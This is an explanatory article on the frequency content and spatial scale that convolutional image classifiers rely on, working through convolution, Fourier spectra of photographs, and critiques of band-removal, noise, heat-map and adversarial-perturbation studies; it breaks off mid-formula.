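# What information convolutional neural networks use: frequency content, spatial scale and the meaning of internal representations

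## What do frequency, scale and feature mean in an image network?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which applies small learned filters at every position of its input. Yann LeCun's group trained such networks on handwritten digits from 1989 onwards. The design spread through computer vision after 2012, when a large CNN beat older methods in the ImageNet photo classification contest. Transformers, a different kind of network, began to displace CNNs in about 2021.

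Training adjusts the filters until the network makes few errors, but it doesn't reveal what the filters detect, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They want to know what level of detail the network's answers depend on, how much of the image affects each internal value, and whether those values correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as an edge, fur or a wheel. A picture of six rows by eight columns is enough to introduce most of the terms needed to discuss these questions.

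### Convolution, channels and the classifier

The picture, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), shows a black vertical bar on a white background. The middle four columns are black (value 0) and the two columns on each side are white (value 1), so every row is 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across this image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, and usually adds a constant. With the kernel [1, −1], each output is a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. The output is 0 where the two pixels are equally bright, 1 where a white pixel is followed by a black one, and −1 where a black pixel is followed by a white one. Most networks then apply a non-linear step, commonly rectification, which replaces negative values with zero.

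| Step | Values along one row |
|---|---|
| Image | 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| After the kernel [1, −1] | 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0 |
| After rectification | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After max-pooling in pairs | 1 0 0 |

A program can learn the kernel, so nobody has to design it. Zhang and colleagues started with random weights, gave the program the image and the desired output, and let it reduce the error step by step. After ten steps the weights were 1.05 and −0.92. The kernel is also selective for orientation. If the image is turned so that the bar is horizontal, the output is zero everywhere.

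The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a stride of two gives the same result as a stride of one followed by discarding every other output. For an input i pixels wide, with p zeros added at each end, a kernel k wide and a stride s, they give the output width as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. The example row has i = 8, p = 0 and k = 2, so a stride of one yields seven values and a stride of two yields four. Those four are all zero because both edges of the bar fall on discarded positions. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, both edges reappear. Subsampling can therefore lose a feature entirely, depending on where it lies.

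Pooling shrinks the map with less risk of this. It divides the map into small windows and keeps one number from each, either the average or, in max-pooling, the largest value. In the table, pooling reduces the first six rectified values to three and leaves out the seventh. The pooled row, 1 0 0, still shows the white-to-black edge, and it stays the same if the bar moves one pixel to the left. Moving the bar one pixel to the right changes the row to 0 1 0, so pooling tolerates only some shifts.

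A layer normally applies many kernels, and each produces its own map, called a channel. Suppose that the example layer has a channel A with the kernel [1, −1] and a channel B with the kernel [−1, 1]. After rectification A responds to white-to-black edges and B to black-to-white ones. Kernels in the next layer take in all the channels at once. In symbols, the value of output channel d at position (i, j) is

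H[i, j, d] = Σ V[a, b, c, d] · X[i + a, j + b, c],

where X is the input, V holds the weights, and the sum runs over the kernel's offsets a and b and over the input channels c.

From here on, a *unit* is one channel of a layer, with the same filter at every position. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units, and a *feature* is whatever property of the input a unit or direction responds to. In the example, A and B are units. The direction A + B responds to vertical edges of either kind, which neither unit does alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that an edge detector in a real network may well be a direction rather than a single unit, because training makes the channels useful jointly.

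A second layer can combine A and B across positions. A kernel that adds A's response on the left to B's response on the right, then subtracts 1, gives a positive value only when both edges are present, so it is a crude detector of dark bars. The receptive field of a unit at one position is the region of the input image that can affect its activation there. It is two neighbouring pixels for the first-layer units, while for the bar detector, after pooling, it spans seven of the eight columns. A later section covers how the receptive field grows in deep networks and how much of it matters in practice.

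A classifier follows the last convolutional layer. It computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the activations and turns the scores into probabilities. Spatial resolution usually falls through the network while the number of channels grows, as in LeNet, LeCun's digit reader. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the first convolution turns a 28 × 28 image into 6 channels of 28 × 28, and pooling reduces these to 14 × 14. A second convolution produces 16 channels of 10 × 10, and pooling reduces these to 5 × 5. Three further layers turn the resulting 400 numbers into 120, then 84, then 10, one for each digit.

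### Images as sums of gratings

The Fourier transform describes the same picture without reference to individual pixels. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, define it as a decomposition of a signal into a weighted sum of sinusoids. For an image the sinusoids are gratings: soft-edged stripes that run across the whole frame. An image W pixels wide and H pixels high is its mean brightness plus a sum of terms

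A(u, v) · cos(2π(ux/W + vy/H) + φ(u, v)).

Here u and v count how many times the grating repeats across and down the image. A is its amplitude, meaning how strong the stripes are, and φ is its phase, meaning where they lie. Brayer's web tutorial shows a grating with 4 cycles across and 16 down. On a square image, its overall frequency is √(4² + 16²), or about 16.5 cycles per image.

The bar picture doesn't vary from top to bottom, so v is always zero. Each row is the sum of a uniform grey of 0.5, a grating of one cycle per image with amplitude 0.65, and a grating of three cycles with amplitude 0.27. With only the grey and the one-cycle grating, the bar is blurred, with values of 1.10, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.10 from the margin to the centre. Adding the three-cycle grating steepens the sides of the bar and matches the pixels exactly.

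The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent alternates white and black pixels, so each cycle takes two pixels. This limit, called the Nyquist limit after the engineer Harry Nyquist, is therefore half the number of pixels along a side, or 4 cycles per image for the eight-column picture and 112 for an image 224 pixels wide. Shrinking an image lowers the limit but does not change the frequency of its contents in cycles per image. Cropping does change the frequency, because a crop half as wide contains half as many stripes.

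Frequencies are easiest to compare by ratio, in octaves. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the ranges from 28 to 56 and from 56 to 112 cycles per image each span one octave, though the second is twice as wide. A low-pass filter keeps frequencies below a chosen limit, a high-pass filter keeps those above it, and a band-pass filter keeps those between two limits.

Most plots of image spectra leave out phase, so it is easy to overlook. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, wrapping around at the edge, both amplitudes stay the same and only the phases change, by an eighth of a cycle for the slow grating and three eighths for the fast one. Phase also affects shape. Reversing the sign of the three-cycle grating preserves both amplitudes but changes the row to roughly 1.2, 0.5, 0.5, −0.2, −0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2, which is a series of steps instead of a clean bar. In photographs the effect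 is strong enough that Elgammal, in lecture slides from Rutgers University, considers phase more important than amplitude for perception.

### The spectrum of natural photographs

In photographs of the natural world, power, which is the square of amplitude, falls as frequency rises. For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) digitised six photographs from England and Greece at 256 × 256 pixels, choosing scenes without buildings or roads. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so power fell roughly as 1/f². By this rule, a grating at 64 cycles per image has about a sixteenth of the amplitude of one at 4 cycles.

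Fine detail makes up a significant part of a photograph even though each fine grating has little power, because there are many more fine gratings than coarse ones. The number of gratings near frequency f is proportional to 2πf, the circumference of a circle of radius f in the (u, v) plane. If each has power k/f², the total between f and 2f is the integral of 2πk/f, which is 2πk · ln 2 for any f, so every octave holds the same energy. Field's six scenes fit this only roughly and differed visibly from one another, but no octave consistently held more energy than the others.

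Field also gave a reason to expect the rule. Stepping back from a scene makes everything in it look smaller, which moves its energy to higher frequencies. Pictures taken from near and far can have the same statistics only if every octave holds the same amount of energy, which requires a 1/f² spectrum. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) cites a more concrete explanation from the physicist Daniel Ruderman, that a photograph is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

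Field's sample of six photographs was small, and he said it might be biased, but later measurements support his result. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 for power, over more than a tenfold range of frequency, in patches from a standard collection of natural images. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen patches of a single photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. The rule is still an average, and Field named a field of grass and the night sky as scenes that would not follow it.

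The power spectrum reveals little about what an individual image contains. The main criticism of it in *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* is that the fifteen Okavango patches have almost the same power spectrum despite their different content. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment by Ruderman that supports this. He wrote the power spectrum as A/f^(2−η), where η measures the departure from an exact 1/f² law, and then converted every greyscale image in his collection to pure black and white. This destroyed all the shading, but η moved only from 0.19 to 0.20. The exponent describes photographs as a class and is nearly useless for telling a cat from a car, but it is useful as a baseline. Filtering out any one octave of a typical photograph removes about the same amount of energy, so if accuracy falls more for one octave than for others, the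 difference needs some explanation other than energy.

### Texture, shape and frequency

Texture is a repeating local pattern that stays recognisable in small patches, such as the wrinkles of an elephant's skin. Local shape is the contours of an object's parts, such as the curve of a tusk. Global shape is the outline or overall arrangement of the object. In the bar picture, a single edge is local shape, and a patch three pixels wide can contain it. But the patch cannot show whether the dark region beyond the edge is a narrow bar or half of the scene, because that depends on where the other edge lies, which is global shape.

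A shape can contain higher frequencies than a texture, so the two can't be equated with low and high frequencies. Fur and grass do contain a lot of fine detail, and a blurred silhouette often remains recognisable, but a grid of eight columns is enough for a counterexample. Consider a second picture in which every row reads 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0. This is a texture because the pattern repeats, and any four neighbouring pixels in a row show all of it. Its only Fourier components are a uniform grey and one grating of two cycles per image. The bar, a single object with an outline, needs a grating of three cycles.

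A low-pass filter that keeps frequencies up to two cycles therefore leaves the stripes intact and blurs the outline of the bar. A high-pass filter that keeps only frequencies above two cycles removes the stripes completely but leaves a trace of the bar, strongest at its two edges. The same is true of larger images. Broad zebra stripes can have a frequency of only a few cycles per image, whereas the sharp boundary of a plain black disc has energy at frequencies up to the limit of the grid, because an abrupt change in brightness requires high frequencies.

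Removing high frequencies from photographs degrades both fine texture and crisp contours. If accuracy drops, researchers cannot tell from that alone which of the two the network needed. To separate them, researchers use images that combine the texture of one class with the shape of another. A later section covers those experiments.

### Present, decodable and relied on

Saying that a network "uses X" can mean that X is present in the image, that X can be decoded from some layer, or that the network's answer depends on X. These claims need different evidence, and the bar picture includes cases where one is true but the next is not.

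Suppose a layer's only kernel is [1, −1] and its input is the picture turned on its side. The horizontal bar is visible in the pixels, but because of the kernel's orientation, the layer outputs zero everywhere, exactly as it would for a blank white sheet. No later layer can recover the bar, since identical inputs produce identical outputs.

Suppose the bar is upright again and a classifier averages the rectified map over all positions, answering "edge" if the average is above zero. With the bar in its original place the map is 0 1 0 0 0 0 0, and with the bar one pixel further right it is 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. The edge's position can be decoded by multiplying the seven values by 1 through 7 in order and adding the results, which gives 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. The classifier's average is one seventh in both cases. Shuffling the map's columns would destroy the position information without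 changing the classifier's answer, so the answer does not rely on position.

Whether information can be decoded also depends on the readout. A weighted sum can recover the position of the edge. A small network can detect whether exactly one of two units is active, but a weighted sum with a single threshold cannot. When an attempt to decode something fails, the information may be gone or the readout may be too simple.

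High accuracy also does not show what a classifier relies on. In every picture with the whole bar in view, a white-to-black edge comes with a black-to-white one. A classifier that uses only channel A and a classifier that uses only channel B will therefore both find the bar every time, and adding more such pictures will not distinguish them. A picture in which the bar runs off the left margin, so that its rows are 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, will distinguish them. It has no white-to-black edge, so channel A does not respond and the first classifier fails, while the second still succeeds. This row is the original one shifted two places to the left with wrap-around, so its amplitude at each frequency is unchanged. Comparing power spectra would therefore show no difference between the picture the first classifier gets right and the one it gets wrong.

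## How is reliance on a frequency band measured?

To find out which frequencies a network relies on, researchers alter only one frequency band of an image and count how many of the network's answers change. They can remove the band, add noise to it, or use an attack algorithm to choose where to disturb the image. Researchers describe all of these methods as tests of frequency reliance or sensitivity, but the methods measure different things and can give conflicting results.

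### Removing a band from the test images

The most direct method takes a network trained on ordinary images and filters only the test images. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They took the Fourier transform of each image, which gives one coefficient (an amplitude and a phase) per grating. They multiplied the coefficients by a mask and transformed the result back into pixels. Their low-pass mask was

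M(u, v) = 1 if √(u² + v²) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise,

with r = 11 cycles per image. A 200-layer network trained on unfiltered photographs misclassified 5.2% of the intact test images and 23.4% of the filtered ones.

The 18% drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network needed the frequencies above 11, because the filtered images also look unlike anything in the training set, which can cause errors by itself. Jo and Bengio also used a mask that deleted each coefficient with probability 0.1, whatever its frequency, and it raised the error to 11.3%. A network trained on images with the same random mask misclassified only 5.9% of them, so most of the increase came from unfamiliarity and not from lost information. The same is true of much of the low-pass result, since a network trained on low-pass images misclassified just 7.1% of them. The accuracy drop shows how one trained network responds to filtered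 images, but it is weak evidence of how much useful information the missing band held.

Removal can also miss a band that the network does use. If two bands supply the same evidence, deleting either one may cost nothing.

The sharp edge of the mask causes another problem. The gratings that the filter removes no longer cancel the ripples of those it keeps, so faint stripes appear beside every contour. This effect, called ringing, is visible in the previous section's blurred bar, which had values of 1.10 and −0.10 where the original had white and black. At an isolated sharp edge, raising the cut-off makes the ripples narrower, but the overshoot stays at about 9% of the step. Jo and Bengio saw artefacts in their filtered images, mostly in the background, and judged that people could still recognise the objects easily, but a network may still react to the ripples.

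A filter that fades out gradually avoids ringing but lets through some of the frequencies it is meant to remove. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, point out that Gaussian blur can leave a good deal of energy in the middle frequencies. For example, a Gaussian filter that halves amplitudes at 28 cycles per image still passes about a quarter of the amplitude at 40. For their own training images, they scrambled the phases of the gratings outside the band of interest, so those gratings kept their strength but no longer lined up into contours. This keeps the power spectrum natural, although the pictures still look strange.

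### Training on filtered images

Researchers can avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images by filtering the training images too, but then they are studying a different network. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split the CIFAR-10 training images into low and high frequencies at a radius r, trained a network on only one of the two parts, and tested it on intact images. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

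| Cut-off r (cycles per image) | Accuracy after low-pass training | Accuracy after high-pass training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks classified more than 93% of their own training images correctly. The experiment therefore measures whether the patterns a network can learn from one band carry over to whole photographs. It doesn't measure what an ordinary network uses, because an ordinary network isn't restricted to one band.

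High frequencies can support classification despite the scores near 10%. A network trained only on frequencies above 8 cycles was tested on images that also contained lower frequencies, which hold about three quarters of the energy of a 32-pixel photograph under a 1/f² spectrum. The patterns it learned may fail once those frequencies return. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered both the training and test images. Their networks correctly classified more than half of the ImageNet photographs from high frequencies that people can barely see.

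### Adding noise to one band

Adding noise to a frequency band corrupts it without removing it. The experimenter generates random pixel values, filters them so that only one band remains, scales them to a chosen strength and adds them to the test image. The experimenter then increases the strength until accuracy falls to a set level, such as 50%. If weak noise is enough, the network is sensitive to that band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare people with networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They added noise in octave-wide bands and reduced the images to 20% contrast so that strong noise would not push pixel values past black or white.

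Octave-wide bands suit this design because a typical photograph has about the same energy in every octave, so noise of a given strength masks each octave to about the same degree. If the bands were equally wide in cycles instead, the same noise would be weak relative to the picture at low frequencies and overwhelming at high ones.

Subramanian and colleagues treat the bands with high noise sensitivity as the useful ones, but a classifier can also be sensitive to a band that carries no useful information. The earlier classifier answers "edge" when the rectified output of the kernel [1, −1] has an average above zero. The bar picture contains no grating of four cycles per image, so that frequency carries no information about the bar, and deleting it changes nothing. But adding a faint four-cycle grating to a blank grey sheet makes neighbouring columns differ in brightness, which raises the average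 above zero, so the classifier answers "edge".

Sensitivity to a frequency band and reliance on it may still go together in practice. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests this in language models that accept images, by comparing each model's sensitivity across frequencies with the accuracy it loses when a filter suppresses each band. In two InternVL3 models, the losses were largest near the peak of sensitivity. Neither model is a CNN, and results from two related models are weak evidence for a general rule.

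### Adding one grating at a time

Yin and colleagues narrowed the noise to a single grating and called the resulting plot a Fourier heat map. For each frequency (i, j) they made a grating U with norm 1, where the norm is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel values. They multiplied it by a strength v and a random sign s, and added it to each colour channel of an image X:

X′ = X + s · v · U(i, j).

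They ran the network on many such images and coloured the point (i, j) by the error rate, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. They used v = 4 and 1,000 test images for CIFAR-10, and v = 15.7 and the whole validation set for ImageNet. The ImageNet grating is fainter despite its larger v, because the norm of a grating with a given amplitude grows with the number of pixels. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, v = 4 gives an amplitude of 0.18 in a 32 × 32 channel, and v = 15.7 gives an amplitude of 0.10 in a 224 × 224 channel.

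The ImageNet map covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, up to 31 cycles per image in each direction out of a possible 112. It therefore provides no evidence about the finest detail in a photograph.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, made similar maps with different conventions. They limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the norm. They plotted the fool ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. They also put the highest frequencies in the centre, where Yin and colleagues put the lowest, so a bright centre has opposite meanings on the two sets of maps.

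With a limit of 10/255 of the brightness range, the most effective single grating changed the predictions of four CNNs on 51% to 82% of CIFAR-10 images. Random noise under the same limit changed the predictions on 5% to 8% of images.

Tsuzuku and Sato trace this to the structure of convolution. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution changes only a grating's amplitude and position, not its frequency. On the eight-column picture, the kernel [1, −1] multiplies the amplitude of a one-cycle grating by 0.77, a three-cycle grating by 1.85 and a four-cycle grating by 2. A later layer can amplify the same frequency again. They prove that for a stack of convolutions with a stride of one and no non-linear steps, the input change that disturbs the output most is always a single grating.

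Real networks contain rectification and pooling, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore repeated the test on a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, trained on the same data. In most cases the perceptron had no such sensitive spots. This suggests that a bright region on a heat map may come from convolution itself rather than from useful information in the photographs at those frequencies.

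### Taking the spectrum of adversarial perturbations

In the last procedure, an algorithm designs the disturbance. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, computes the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that increases the network's error fastest. It moves the image a small step in that direction, trims any change above a fixed limit, and repeats.

Shao and colleagues limited their attacks to 4/255. They took the difference between each successful attack and its original image, computed the Fourier transform, added up the power at each frequency over all orientations, and divided by the total power. They call the result a reliance profile because they reason that a tightly limited attack will concentrate its changes at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. However, the attack does not remove anything from the image, so the profile, like a heat map, measures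 the network's sensitivity to each frequency, which may or may not match how much the network uses it.

The profile could also depend on the attack. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations always depend on how the attacker builds them. Shao and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with two other limits, a version of PGD that restricts the norm, and a one-step attack. The profiles were highly consistent, so the choice among common gradient attacks made little difference for their networks.

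Adding up power over orientations raises the totals at high frequencies, because each octave contains four times as many gratings as the one below. If one counts frequencies up to 112 cycles per image, white noise has 75% of its power between 56 and 112. Random noise would therefore produce a profile that rises towards high frequencies. Yin and colleagues, who plotted each coefficient separately, described the perturbations for an ordinary network as uniformly spread over frequencies. Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each network with a baseline network, since the extra gratings affect both profiles equally.

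Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, take the Fourier transform of the gradient itself, without using an attack. They prove that this equals the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients, so one gradient per image replaces a separate test for every frequency. However, it measures only the effect of extremely small changes.

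### Why bands must be matched

A comparison between frequency bands means little if one band contains far more of the image's energy than another. Under a 1/f² power spectrum, each octave holds equal energy. A 32×32-pixel image has four octaves: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 cycles per image. A disc of radius 4 centered on zero frequency covers the first two. It contains 49 of the 1,024 coefficients, fewer than 5%, and one of those is the image's mean brightness. Excluding the mean, deleting the disc would remove about half of the image's energy by the octave rule, or 54% if 1/f² is summed over the actual grid.

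Bands of equal width also hold unequal amounts of energy. Krishnamachari and colleagues define low, medium and high frequencies as equal thirds of the spectrum's radius. In a 224-pixel photograph with a 1/f² spectrum, those thirds hold about 77%, 13% and 8% of the energy, and the rest lies in the corners of the spectrum. Deleting the low third would therefore probably do more damage than deleting either of the others, even to a network with no preference for low frequencies.

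In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) divided the spectrum into disjoint rings. They averaged the spectrum over a test set, left out the mean brightness, and chose the radii so that each ring held an equal share of the energy. They used five rings of 20% for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, and ten rings of 10% for a set of ImageNet animals and a set of faces, both at 160 pixels. They then deleted one ring at a time from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy for three families of CNN.

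Which frequencies mattered depended mostly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 the third and fourth rings mattered most, and on the house numbers the second and third. On the animals and faces, lower frequencies tended to matter more. The choice of architecture changed the size of the drops but not the pattern, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a high-frequency bias was not clear-cut and that "mid-frequency" would better describe what they saw.

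Their matching is flawed, though, because they define the energy of a coefficient as its magnitude instead of its squared magnitude, the usual definition. In a photograph, magnitude falls as 1/f while the number of coefficients at frequency f grows in proportion to f, so the total magnitude is about the same at every frequency. Rings with equal shares of magnitude therefore have roughly equal widths instead of each spanning an octave. On an ideal 32-pixel photograph, the innermost of the five rings would hold about half of the energy as usually defined.

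The paper's own measurements also suggest that the rings were not properly matched. Deleting a ring causes a mean squared pixel error proportional to the squared energy in that ring, so properly matched rings would all cause the same error. For the animal and face images, the error instead fell steeply towards the outer rings.

This strengthens the CIFAR-10 result, because removing rings with less energy than the innermost one lowered accuracy more, but it weakens the result for animals and faces, where removing the rings that mattered most also changed the image most. Abello and colleagues also divided each accuracy drop by the mean squared error to correct for these unequal changes, and the middle to high rings then had the highest ratios on all four datasets. The ratio somewhat overstates the importance of the outer rings, because even a small drop caused by unfamiliarity looks large when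 divided by a tiny error.

### What counts as high frequency

Papers give frequencies in several units. For an image N pixels wide, f cycles per image equals f/N cycles per pixel, or 2f/N as a share of the Nyquist limit. Studies of human vision use cycles per degree of visual angle, which is f divided by the number of degrees the image spans. A network has no viewing distance, so this unit makes sense only in comparisons with people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) uses data from people who viewed images spanning 3 degrees, so the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image ran from 9.3 to 18.7 cycles per degree.

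"High frequency" has no agreed meaning in any of these units. A frequency of 12 cycles per image is 75% of the highest frequency a 32-pixel image can represent, but about 11% of the highest for a 224-pixel image.

| Study | Image width (pixels) | "High" begins at (cycles per image) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Bengio, house numbers | 32 | 4.25 | 27% |
| Jo and Bengio, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 11 | 69% |
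| Wang and colleagues, sample images | 32 | 12 | 75% |
| Shao and colleagues | 224 | 56 | 50% |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | 224 | 75 | 67% |

Other papers use different boundaries. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines "high" as the top fifth of the range, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) splits the spectrum at a radius of 40, which would be 36% of the limit for a 224-pixel image.

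The shape of the boundary also varies between studies. Yin and colleagues use squares instead of discs. Their high-pass filter keeps a square centred on the highest frequency, so it passes only gratings that are fine both across and down the image. The bar picture doesn't vary from top to bottom, so this filter would erase it completely, including its sharp edges.

These differences matter most when someone applies a result from small images to large ones. Detail at 12 cycles per image counts as high frequency in a CIFAR-10 picture, but in a 224-pixel photograph of the same scene it is coarse, easily visible structure.

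## Which frequencies do trained networks rely on?

Studies disagree about whether CNNs depend mainly on low, middle or high frequencies. The earliest evidence comes from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. Later studies used ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, and one tested people and networks on the same images.

### Errors on low-pass photographs

Jo and Bengio suspected that CNNs learn surface regularities of a photo collection instead of what the objects look like. To test this, they changed the images' statistics while keeping the objects easy for a person to recognise. A network that had learned the objects should then do about as well as before. Fourier filtering suits this test because most of a photograph's energy lies at low and middle frequencies, so a picture can lose its highest frequencies and remain recognisable. Jo and Bengio used the low-pass and random masks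 described in the previous section, which they tuned by eye.

These are the CIFAR-10 errors of their 200-layer network for every combination of training and test images:

| Training images | Intact test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly masked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly masked | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

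The network trained on low-pass images, which contained no frequencies above 11 cycles, had an error rate on intact photographs only 1.1 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Removing those frequencies from the photographs raised the ordinary network's error rate by 18 points, so it relied on detail that it could have classified nearly as well without. Depth made little difference, since a 92-layer network misclassified 25.8% of the low-pass images. On the house numbers, the ordinary network's error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

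Abello and colleagues read these results as the first evidence that networks are biased towards high frequencies, though they added that those frequencies were "not indispensable". The table supports the narrower claim that an ordinary network's error rises under the random mask and rises more when the high frequencies are removed.

Training on all three kinds of image nearly closed the gaps. Jo and Bengio thought that such a network had probably learned to tolerate the particular filters in its training set, rather than learned the objects any better.

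### Eight photographs and a table

Wang and colleagues opened their paper with eight CIFAR-10 test photographs for which an ordinary 18-layer network relied on high frequencies. They split each photograph into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image. The network correctly classified the whole photographs and the high-frequency parts, in which a person can hardly see anything. It misclassified the low-frequency parts, which look almost identical to the originals to a person.

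The table in the previous section, from the same paper, supports the opposite conclusion. Networks trained on low-pass images classified up to 77% of intact photographs correctly, while most of those trained on high-pass images did little better than guessing.

One reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues selected the eight photographs because they show the effect. In a later article for AIhub, they put the number of such images at about 600. If all of them come from the 10,000 test images, that is 6% of the set, and some would show the effect by chance. If low-pass filtering changes about 18% of the answers from right to wrong, as it did for Jo and Bengio's network, and the network guesses on the high-pass versions, about 180 images would show the effect by chance, or more for a less accurate network. Six hundred is probably too many for chance alone, but it is still a small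 minority of the test set.

The two results also concern different kinds of network. The eight photographs show an ordinary network's predictions, while each network in the table was trained on only one frequency band.

The test images were intact photographs, which handicapped the high-pass networks both because they contained unfamiliar low frequencies and because their high-frequency detail was much fainter than in the training images. The high-frequency part of a photograph is almost black on its own, so Wang and colleagues rescaled the filtered images to the usual range of pixel values before training.

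Preparation or training may have lowered the low-pass scores too. With a cut-off of 16, which removes only the corners of a 32-pixel image's spectrum, the network scored 77.1%, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary network in the same paper. Jo and Bengio's low-pass network scored 93.7% on intact images with a more severe cut-off of 11, but it had far more layers and its training included shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Low frequencies clearly score higher than high ones in Wang's table, but the absolute scores are a poor guide to how much information each band contains.

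On AIhub, Wang and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for using only low frequencies, so it may learn a mixture of low and high ones. They say they are not claiming that networks tend towards high frequencies.

They found a similar mixture in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. A detector built on a 50-layer CNN had a mean average precision of 35.6% on photographs from the COCO collection. This score rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections. With only the frequencies below 128 cycles per image, it fell to 27.5%, and with only those above, to 10.7%. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, the detector recognised some objects better without the high frequencies.

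### Larger photographs

In *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested several families of pretrained CNNs and two kinds of vision transformer on low-pass and high-pass filtered ImageNet test photographs at 224 pixels. (This is a different Zhang from the textbook author.) As they raised the low-pass cut-off, accuracy rose slowly up to 7 cycles per image, quickly from there to 56, and slowly again beyond that. When they removed low frequencies instead, accuracy had dropped steeply by a cut-off of 28 cycles, and the networks could rarely classify an image from its high frequencies alone. The more accurate networks gained their advantage mainly from the low and middle frequencies.

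This is partly because frequencies below 28 cycles per image hold about 70% of the energy in a 224-pixel photograph, assuming a 1/f² power spectrum.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network scored substantially lower when high frequencies were removed, although they concluded that a lack of high frequencies has little effect. The network scored 73.2% with a cut-off of 145 cycles, which removes almost nothing. At cut-offs of 85, 65 and 45 it scored 69.4%, 63.1% and 53.1%. Networks that they trained from scratch on images with those three cut-offs scored 72.5%, 72.1% and 70.6%. Removing everything above 45 cycles therefore lowered the score by 20 points for the ordinary network, but by less than 3 points for the network trained without those frequencies.

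Jo and Bengio found the same pattern on small images. The highest frequencies add little that a network could not learn from the rest of the image, but networks trained in the ordinary way make more errors when those frequencies are removed. Some of the 20 points must again come from the networks' unfamiliarity with filtered images.

Zhang and colleagues also found that averages over the whole test set hide large differences between classes. Accuracy for some classes depended on a narrow band of low frequencies, and the networks tended to recognise these classes best. Other classes needed a broad range that extended to high frequencies. For the barn spider, adding high frequencies lowered accuracy, and the networks increasingly mistook the animal for a harvestman, another arachnid.

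The frequencies a network relies on also depend on the size of the object. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged one photograph of a spider and cropped it back to the original number of pixels, the frequencies that mattered became lower. This is expected if the network responds to particular details of the spider, because doubling the spider's size keeps those details the same but halves their frequency in cycles per image. A preferred band measured on ImageNet therefore partly reflects how large objects usually appear in ImageNet photographs.

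### People and networks under the same noise

Subramanian and colleagues applied the noise method from the previous section to 14 people and 76 pretrained networks, most of them CNNs. Both had to identify the object in a grey ImageNet photograph, choosing among 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. The people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could look at each picture for as long as they liked.

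The noise filled one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Its standard deviation was 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, where black is 0 and white is 1. Subramanian and colleagues converted each band's 50% threshold into a sensitivity score: 4 if noise of 0.02 was enough, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. They then fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve to the seven scores,

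f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

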